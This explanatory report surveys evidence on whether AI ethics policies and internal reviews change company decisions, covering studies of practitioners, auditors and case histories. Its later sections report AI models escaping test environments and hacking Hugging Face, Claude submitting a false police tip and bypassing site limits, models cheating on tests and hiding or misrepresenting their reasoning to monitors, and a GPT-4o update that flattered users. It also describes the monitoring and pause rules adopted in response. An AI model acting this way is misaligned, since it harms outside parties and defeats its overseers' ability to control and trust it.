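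The interviews help explain why support matters. One product manager said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Another trusted that colleagues had approved a tool as responsible before it reached him. Smith and colleagues call these managers guardrails rather than gatekeepers, because the managers saw themselves as upholding standards that senior leaders set. Ethics staff who focus on persuading product managers may therefore be appealing to people who think the decision belongs to someone else.

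### Why the survey can't establish cause

Each survey respondent described both their company's policies and their own practices, at a single point in time. People who do ethics work are more likely to know the rules about it, which could by itself produce a strong association between reported policies and practices.

For example, suppose a company with a policy has 100 employees. Twenty of them test for fairness, and 16 of those know about the policy. Of the 80 who don't test, 32 know about it. In a survey, 48 people would report a policy, of whom 16 test and 32 don't. The other 52 would report no policy, of whom 4 test and 48 don't. The odds ratio would be (16/32)/(4/48) = 6, even though all 100 people work under the same policy.

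Practice can also shape policy. Some of the organisations in the interviews had turned their teams' informal habits into official procedures. Smith and colleagues suggest that companies which publish principles often start training at the same time, which could explain why the two went together so closely.

Respondents may also have exaggerated what they did. Smith and colleagues counted any use of generative AI at work, including chatbots, so someone who kept customer data out of a chatbot could report protecting privacy without having developed any AI. Google funded the research, and a large Californian technology company helped recruit interviewees, though Smith and colleagues promised participants that the company would not see their answers.

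Committed leaders probably make a difference, since many practitioners in other studies say they do. But the survey can't be used to estimate how much more ethics work a company would get by adopting a policy. A better study would obtain the policies from the companies themselves and follow the same teams before and after a policy change.

In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao (2026) avoided some of these problems by examining files instead of asking people. Many developers now use configuration files to give standing instructions to coding agents, which are AI systems that write software. Gao used a language model to classify 40,079 such files from 8,893 projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. About 39% of the files and 62% of the projects contained at least one statement related to an ethical principle.

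The statements mostly concerned developers, maintainers and other people involved in the projects, rather than the public. GitHub projects are also not a sample of companies. And instructions to agents are closer to policies than to completed tasks, since nobody has tested whether the agents follow them.

### Does a code of ethics change decisions?

Researchers can test whether a policy causes a difference by choosing at random who gets it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tried this with the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing professionals, in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*

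In one study, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers imagined joining a fictional company as a lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code of ethics, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, on topics such as collecting user data, code quality and whether to report a problem, and for each one either chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

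The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software hid cars' real emissions during official tests. Of the professionals who saw the code, 21 of 49 (43%) said they would build the cheating software, compared with 21 of 56 (38%) of those who didn't. Yet 100 of the 105 professionals thought ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for an organisation's success.

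The code may still have had an effect. With groups of this size, the margin of error on the difference between the professionals' answers to that question is about 19 percentage points either way, so a code that improved decisions by five or ten points would probably have gone unnoticed. The comparison group had also read that ethics was central to the company, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general statement. And McNamara and colleagues measured what people said they would do, not what they did.

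The experiment is also old, and its dilemmas were about software in general. Nobody seems to have replicated it directly with AI developers. Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, while others found no effect. Showing people a code once probably does little. The experiment didn't test a company policy with reviewers and deadlines, which is a much stronger intervention.

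McNamara and colleagues got a clearer result from a question they added about the news. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them would have built the cheating software. The story itself may not have been the reason, since students who follow the news may differ in other ways. But the result fits a later experiment by Nahar and colleagues, in which vivid stories of harm made practitioners think harder.

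### Do ethics practices change products?

Some start-ups have made sacrifices for their principles, which is better evidence of commitment than a published statement. Of the 93 firms with principles that Bessen and colleagues surveyed, 37 (40%) said these had led them to turn down business, 33 (35%) to stop using some training data and 10 (11%) to dismiss an employee. More than half reported at least one of these steps.

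Dropping data changes what a model learns from, and turning away a customer changes who can use it. Few other answers in any large survey concern the product or its use. But the survey covered only firms with principles, and only the steps they took because of them. A founder without written principles may also refuse to sell to an authoritarian police force. Unless both groups are asked the same question, nobody can tell whether principles make a refusal more likely. Bessen and colleagues acknowledge that some of these steps could have happened anyway.

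Firms that shared data with a large technology company were more likely to take all three steps. The gap was 23 percentage points for turning down business and 15 for dropping data. Firms with GDPR experience were 18 points more likely to drop data, but this result is partly circular because deleting data to comply with the law was one way to count as having GDPR experience. Some founders may have attributed legally required deletions to their principles.

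Dropping data doesn't necessarily make a product fairer. Developers may need information about sex or ethnicity to find and correct a bias in a model. A start-up that deletes this information on principle has given something up to change its product, and may have made it worse.

*The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), the conference version of the study by Bessen and colleagues, reports that firms with ethics policies were more likely than firms without them to seek expert advice, offer bias training, look for more diverse data, and hire women and ethnic minorities as programmers. These comparisons mostly concern tasks and staffing, though, and a founder who cares about ethics might do all of these things as well as write a policy.

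### Auditors whose advice nobody took

People who audit AI systems are well placed to see whether ethics work leads to changes. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) identified 189 organisations involved in such audits and received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had worked on an audit. In this survey, 80% of auditors said that companies had not implemented changes they recommended.

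That figure is compatible with very different success rates. If each auditor made ten recommendations, and companies implemented each with a probability of 85%, the chance that at least one was not implemented would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. The same 80% could come from auditors whose advice companies almost always ignored. In future surveys, researchers should ask auditors how many recommendations they made and what happened to them.

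Of the 43 auditors who answered questions about their powers, 28 (65%) had no commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time, and 23 (53%) couldn't require specific changes before release. None of the auditors who worked inside the company they audited lacked access to the data or technical details they needed, compared with half or more of the outsiders. So insiders could generally find problems, but they didn't necessarily have the authority to get them fixed. One internal auditor at a social media company had seen workshops lead to a few product tweaks, but never to changes in the model, code or data.

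This survey also dates from before most of today's AI laws, and 90 of the 152 respondents were in the United States. Some companies have since given reviewers more authority, but newer interviews suggest that many limits remain. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) looks separately at which practices ethics professionals introduce and whether these change products, two questions that other studies often combine. The professionals could get products changed by appealing to regulation or product quality, but these arguments weren't enough for a wider range of ethical concerns. The professionals had to choose their interventions within what the paper calls a "limited decision space".

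Given this result, changes are most likely where an ethical concern can also be raised as a quality or legal problem. For example, staff could argue for fixing a CV-screening tool because it crashes on some applicants' files or because it breaks discrimination law. An ethics professional who thinks software shouldn't rank applicants at all could make neither argument.

### An experiment that measured the algorithms

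*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct evidence on products. About 400 AI engineers each developed an algorithm to predict people's math performance. The researchers randomly varied the engineers' incentives, training data, awareness of bias and technical knowledge of AI ethics. They compared 8.2 million predictions with the actual performance of 20,000 people.

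Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder and responding more to incentives when they had it. A company that wants fairer models may therefore gain more by paying for representative data than by trying to change its engineers' attitudes. Some engineers who seem indifferent might be reacting to data that makes a good result impossible.

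Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that engineers wrote less biased code if they were women, belonged to a minority or scored low on a test of implicit bias. That is a reason not to treat hiring women and minorities as proof that a company's products are fair. There are still good reasons to hire a diverse team, and Bessen and colleagues cite the same research as showing that diversity reduces prediction errors.

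This experiment has a much stronger design than a survey, because random assignment supports causal conclusions and the researchers measured the algorithms themselves. But it covers only one prediction task, and an experiment can't easily reproduce pressure from a manager to launch quickly. It also dates from 2020, so it can't show how people behave when they build on someone else's generative model without seeing the training data.

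### Do the products harm fewer people?

None of these studies compares how many people a company's products harmed before and after it adopted an ethics practice. Even professional auditors often lack the information to make that comparison. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 18 of 43 auditors (42%) had no access to reports of harm after a system's release. About a third of those who answered a related question were unfamiliar with such reporting or didn't include it in their audits.

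Companies increasingly have some of the data. According to Deng and colleagues, practitioners in recent studies document incidents that users report, and some build internal databases of them. Raw counts of these reports would be misleading, though, because a company that opens a good reporting channel will receive more reports even if its products have become safer, and one that makes complaining difficult will appear to do little harm.

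Rare harms are hard to study. Suppose 1% of a company's products cause a serious incident each year and a new review would halve that to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 4,700 products with the review and 4,700 without it. Microsoft, one of the largest companies in the field, reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in its most recent reporting year. Reviews may therefore have such benefits even though evidence is lacking, but a company can't cite a few years without a serious incident as proof that its reviews work.

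Common harms are easier to measure. Deng and colleagues want researchers to spend less effort listing the obstacles to ethics work and more on testing solutions inside companies. For example, a vendor that sells a CV-screening tool to 200 employers could give a random half of them a version with fairness corrections before the rest, and compare how many qualified women and men each half interviewed and hired. This would also show whether recruiters override the corrected ranking, which testing the model alone would not.

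## Which projects and launches have internal reviews changed?

Internal reviews have led AI companies to turn down projects, restrict or delay products and, in 2026, interrupt the training of some of their most powerful models. Managers have also rushed reviews, bypassed them and launched products against reviewers' advice. Outsiders can't tell which happens more often, because companies publish few of these decisions. But enough is known about some cases to compare who had authority, when they used it and what the company lost as a result.

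### Projects that ethics panels turned down

In September 2020, Google Cloud considered building an AI system to help a financial company decide whom to lend to. It expected credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. An ethics committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, which Google staff called Lemonaid, reviewed such deals. In October its members voted unanimously against the project because they thought a system that learned from past lending could repeat discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups. They also ruled out all other deals related to creditworthiness until Google could deal with this problem.

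The details come from Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters report based on interviews with the AI ethics chiefs of Google, Microsoft and IBM. All three chiefs had a reason to present their panels as effective, and it is unclear whether Google's sales staff argued for the deal. Still, the committee gave up an obvious commercial opportunity, though it told the sales team that Google Cloud hoped to develop credit-related products someday.

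Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, IBM's AI board, made up of about 20 department leaders, turned down a client that wanted a facial recognition system to detect fevers and face coverings. The board decided that manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on privacy, because nobody would keep the photos in a database. Ethics staff at other companies have found it hard to argue that a product doesn't need AI at all, but IBM's board had the power to make that decision itself.

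In 2020, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a company-wide panel of more than a dozen top executives and engineers, held back new services that read emotions from faces, partly because people in different cultures associate the same expression with different feelings. But a service Google had released in 2015 already labeled photos of people as showing joy, sorrow, anger or surprise. A second Google Cloud committee began reviewing that service only in 2021. Panels probably find it easier to refuse a new product than to withdraw an old one, because no customer depends on it yet.

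### Products released late or with limits

Microsoft's Custom Neural Voice can imitate a person's voice from a short recording. It could help people with speech impairments, but also someone who wants to fake a politician's speech. According to Euronews, Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel, which included specialists in human rights, data science and engineering, debated the product for more than two years and consulted the company's president, Brad Smith. The panel approved a full release in February 2021, on the condition that Microsoft verified the consent of the person whose voice it copied. A team that included staff trained in the company's AI policy also had to approve each purchase.

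In June 2022, Microsoft withdrew features of its Azure Face service that estimated people's emotions, age and gender from photos, which customers were already using. Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, said that experts inside and outside the company had pointed to the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are and the difficulty of inferring them from faces across regions and groups. Microsoft made the decision as part of applying its Responsible AI Standard, which requires a system to solve its intended problem.

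New customers lost access to the features immediately, and existing customers had a year to stop using them. Microsoft still planned to use them in some of its own products for disabled people, such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind users. The company announced these changes itself but didn't say how much money the features earned or whether product staff objected, so it is hard to judge how much it gave up.

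Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework, differed by linking decisions to a model's measured capabilities. The chief executive and a designated officer decided which level of safeguards a model needed. Before the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, staff ran the tests described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) and couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

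Because of the review, Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards as a precaution. It made the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) harder to steal and added narrow protections against misuse for such weapons. In *Claude 4 You*, the blogger thezvi supported the decision, arguing that a company that might soon need these safeguards already needs them.

### Hurried and bypassed reviews

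In 2022, Microsoft's ethics and society team tested Bing Image Creator, which generates pictures from a written description. According to Platformer, a technology newsletter, the team warned in a memo that the tool could imitate living artists closely enough to hurt their livelihoods. The team suggested blocking artists' names in users' requests. Employees said the company launched the tool in test countries without blocking the names. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

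The team could advise on the launch but not block it, and Microsoft disbanded the team the following March. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) described technology companies at the time as intent on moving fast, even at the expense of their own ethics teams.

Formal authority didn't always help either. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's prior approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times about the test in 2024. Microsoft first denied that it had used GPT-4, then confirmed his account.

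The New York Times also reported that Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023 even though two reviewers had recommended against the launch. They thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team, reportedly removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. She replied that reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether an experiment like Bard went ahead, and that she had corrected mistakes and added risks to the document.

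The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI staff had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o, released that May, into a single week. Some employees said the company had sent invitations to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. A member of the testing team confirmed the tight schedule but thought the tests had been sufficient. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for staff.

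A rushed review can still reach the right answer, but it leaves staff very little room to decide against launching on schedule. If managers have already set the launch date and invited the guests, a tester who finds something ambiguous in the last two days has to ask them to cancel the launch rather than allow an extra week of tests.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some expert testers had said that the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. It went ahead because the formal tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the update. The model then flattered people and agreed with them so readily that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release even when the metrics looked good.

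This case is unusually useful because OpenAI published the testers' advice, its reason for ignoring it and what happened afterwards. Nobody seems to have hidden anything or broken a rule. The managers had one measure of user satisfaction and a few experts who felt uneasy, and they trusted the measure. Ethics staff at other companies have described the same difficulty when they can't quantify a concern.

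### When a company changes its own rules

Reviewers also lose power if the company rewrites the rules they enforce. In February 2025, Google rewrote its AI principles and deleted the list of banned applications, such as weapons, that it had published after the Project Maven protests. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, defended the change by citing global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development.

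Google now promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and it weighs a project's benefits against its risks. Under the old list, a reviewer could reject a system for selecting bombing targets simply because it was part of a weapon. Now the reviewer has to persuade colleagues that the risks are too great. Google announced the change but hasn't published what its ethics staff advised.

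Frontier safety frameworks have also become more flexible. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pausing the training of more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The new version replaced this general promise with a public roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with review by outsiders in some cases. Changes to the policy need the approval of Anthropic's board.

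Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. Bill Foster, an American congressman, told Reuters in 2021 that companies asked to give up profits for a social goal reply, "What about our shareholders and our competitors?"

A company has some reason to drop a promise it no longer expects to keep, because outsiders may otherwise rely on it. But by making such a promise, the company decides what it will do before billions of dollars depend on the decision. Without the promise, safety staff who want to stop a training run must win the argument when it is hardest to win, with a competitor about to release something better. Dropping the promise also leaves California less to enforce under its law on published frameworks.

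### Pauses in training

Both companies nevertheless paused some training in the summer of 2026. In July, two OpenAI models, one unreleased, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each type of work before letting it resume.

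On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, another unreleased model, had "critical" cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "critical" roughly means that a model can find and exploit serious, unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards.

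On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirmed a wider pause. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model tries out actions and receives rewards for good results. The largest planned run of this kind remained on hold, as did much of the other work with Astra. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) also reported the decision.

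Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. She writes that OpenAI had determined Astra presented a critical risk, but OpenAI itself said that Astra might present one. So OpenAI acted before it had proof, much as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4.

In its statement, OpenAI doesn't say which staff recommended the pause or whether anyone opposed it. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI told reporters that the Hugging Face attack had made the new safeguards more urgent, but that they were not a direct reaction to it. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the pause was due to the written threshold and how much to the attack, which was embarrassing and which the whole industry was discussing.

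OpenAI also gave staff a new rule for stopping work. Automated monitors check training and tests in which the more capable models use tools. If the monitors detect that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Unless these teams establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the run. The rule requires anyone who wants to continue to show that it is safe, whereas ethics staff usually have to persuade others to stop.

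The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate their outputs. OpenAI also said that the stricter security had brought great cost and delays to its research. These suggest a real change, though the company hasn't published figures that would let outsiders check the total.

Some people doubted OpenAI's explanation for pausing training. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) describes internet users who asked what evidence outsiders would see that OpenAI's models met the new standard. Others suspected marketing, or thought AI companies could use safety as an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. A delay was bad for business because investors were already disappointed with OpenAI's growth, but an explanation that made its models sound powerful could have been welcome.

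The pause was also limited. Sam Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the slowdown would affect later ones. OpenAI began a new training run on 28 August, only ten days after announcing the pause. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company paused training again in September, after a research model escaped from a restricted environment. The first pause had evidently not fixed the problem, but the second suggests that stopping had become a realistic option.

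OpenAI also plans to revise the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The current version focuses on what a model can do, but the Hugging Face attack also raised the question of what a model does while it is being developed. A broader framework would be an improvement if it still made clear when work has to stop.

### Anthropic's pause and its live web tests

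*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported on 19 August that, according to Anthropic, its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compared the two companies' decisions.

Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during security tests run without their normal cyber safeguards. Anthropic reassigned some teams, and each had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). This condition is much clearer than a promise to resume when things seem safer, although outsiders would need to know the criteria to judge how demanding they were.

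Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes other changes. A new automatic filter looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the model's action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched records of recent internal tests of unreleased models. It found that the models had made use of several mistakes in how staff had set up the test environments, but it found no case in which this had compromised an outside system.

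In October, Anthropic restricted its tests further. A version of Claude had been told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported. The police criticised the company for taking about two months to detect and report it.

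Claude had also submitted other real forms and worked around restrictions on websites. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Customers' access to Claude didn't change.

Anthropic announced the decision itself, and hasn't said who proposed it or whether a rule required it. The decision probably made the tests less realistic, since an agent that works with copies of websites may behave differently on real ones. But strangers had not agreed to take part in Anthropic's experiments, and a police force shouldn't have to sort a company's test data from real evidence. A good review would have identified these problems before anyone ran the test. An impact assessment that listed the people affected by the test, as well as those affected by the finished product,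 would have included the owners of those web pages.

### Models that staff don't think are safe to release

By November, many employees at both companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates who spoke to Axios (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and staff had found them difficult or even impossible to control in some internal tests.

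Researchers said that reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so a more capable model can also become better at cheating on them. They also said that some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or misled them about it. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully."

Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people who knew the models well feared the companies would put profit first.

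OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility started in training. It added that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

The sources were anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small share of two large companies. Axios also didn't report that either company had overruled a reviewer to release one of these models. The models were still unreleased, which could mean that the reviews were effective, or that the models were too expensive to offer to customers or not quite finished.

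Anthropic's reply contains a good argument against relying mainly on pre-release review. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, and Claude sent the police a false tip during an internal test. Neither incident required public access to the model. For the most capable models, companies need one review before starting a large training run and another before giving the model tools or an internet connection.

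### What the effective reviews have in common

The table compares seven decisions in which a review or a safety rule changed what a company did.

| Decision | When it came | Written threshold | Effect on business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google turns down credit scoring (2020) | Before accepting the deal | None reported | Gave up a potentially large market |
| IBM turns down fever detection (2020) | Before accepting the job | None reported | Lost one job |
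| Microsoft restricts voice imitation (2021) | Before full release | None reported | Sold the product, but late |
| Microsoft withdraws emotion recognition (2022) | After release | Partly, through its Standard | Unknown |
| Anthropic adds safeguards to Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Before release | Yes | Released the model |
| OpenAI pauses training (2026) | During development | Yes | Delayed some research |
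| Anthropic cuts live web access in tests (2026) | After incidents | None reported | Less realistic tests |

In every case in the table, the people who made the decision could enforce it. That is almost true by definition, because the table excludes decisions that nobody enforced, so a comparison with the failures is more informative. Microsoft's ethics and society team could only write a memo about Bing Image Creator, whereas its Sensitive Uses panel could hold back the voice product until it was satisfied. But the Deployment Safety Board also had formal authority, and Microsoft still ran its test in India without the board's approval. A power to block works only if a product team can't launch without the reviewers' approval, or faces consequences for doing so.

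Early involvement also helped. Google Cloud's committee reviewed the credit-scoring deal before engineers had built anything, so it didn't have to cancel anyone's work or move a launch date. GPT-4o's testers, by contrast, had a week to test the model. Microsoft reversed an earlier decision when it withdrew emotion recognition, but it had to let customers keep using the features for a year while they adapted.

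A written threshold seems helpful but not essential. Google, IBM and Microsoft relied on their panels' judgement, which suited questions that no test score could answer, such as whether a camera was a reasonable way to find people with a fever. A threshold is more useful when a company is under pressure to keep going, because staff can point to a decision that its leaders made earlier. It also helps if the threshold covers uncertainty. If OpenAI's staff had needed to prove that Astra was dangerous, they might have had to continue the work that worried them.

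The role of commercial interest is harder to judge. A biased lending system could have brought Google lawsuits and bad press, so the committee's decision may have been good for the company in the long run. Panel members could have noticed this without being cynical. The ethics chiefs told Reuters that acting responsibly was in their companies' financial interest. The decisions also cost fairly little for companies of their size, since Google turned down a market it hadn't entered and Anthropic still released Claude Opus 4.

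None of the seven decisions permanently stopped a product that a company's future depended on. OpenAI's pause came closest to its main business, and it lasted two weeks for the models nearest to release. Reviewers can therefore probably stop a side project or change the conditions of a major launch. No public example shows whether they could overrule the chief executive and cancel a flagship model that was ready to sell.

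### Which decisions become public

Companies themselves reported most of the successful cases above, and they have good reasons to publicize their own restraint. Accounts of the failures come mostly from former employees and leaked documents. Ordinary changes, such as an extra test or a clearer warning to users, may well be most of what reviewers achieve, but they interest neither publicity departments nor journalists.

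An invented example shows how misleading the result can be. Suppose reviewers at one company look at 1,000 projects in a year. They stop 10 and get smaller changes to 190. Managers launch another 20 against their advice. The company announces 5 of the 10 stopped projects, and journalists find out about 2 of the 20 launches. Outsiders then know of seven cases, and reviewers stopped the project in five of them (71%). But managers overruled reviewers twice as often as reviewers stopped a project. Outsiders also never hear about the 190 smaller changes, which make up 95% of the 200 projects that the reviews changed or stopped.

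The bias can also make a review process look worse than it is. If the company announced nothing and a disgruntled employee leaked ten of the overruled reviews, the same process would look like a complete failure. A company that admits its mistakes, as OpenAI did with the version of GPT-4o that flattered users, may look worse than one that keeps quiet.

Companies could correct much of this by publishing how many projects their reviewers approved, approved with conditions and rejected, and how often managers overruled them. Microsoft publishes the number of its reviews but not their results. Rejection rates would still need careful reading, because a low one might mean that reviewers were weak or that product teams had learned to drop bad ideas before asking. A few detailed examples of ordinary changes would help outsiders tell the difference.

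Outside investigators can learn more if they have access to staff and records. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters in 2021 that company ethics committees could be better than any other solution if they became transparent and independent, but he didn't think this was realistic. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the incidents in which Claude had attacked real systems. METR would initially have eight weeks. It could read records from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who had permission to share confidential information. Similar access to a sample of ordinary launches would let an investigator compare reviewers' advice with what the company released.
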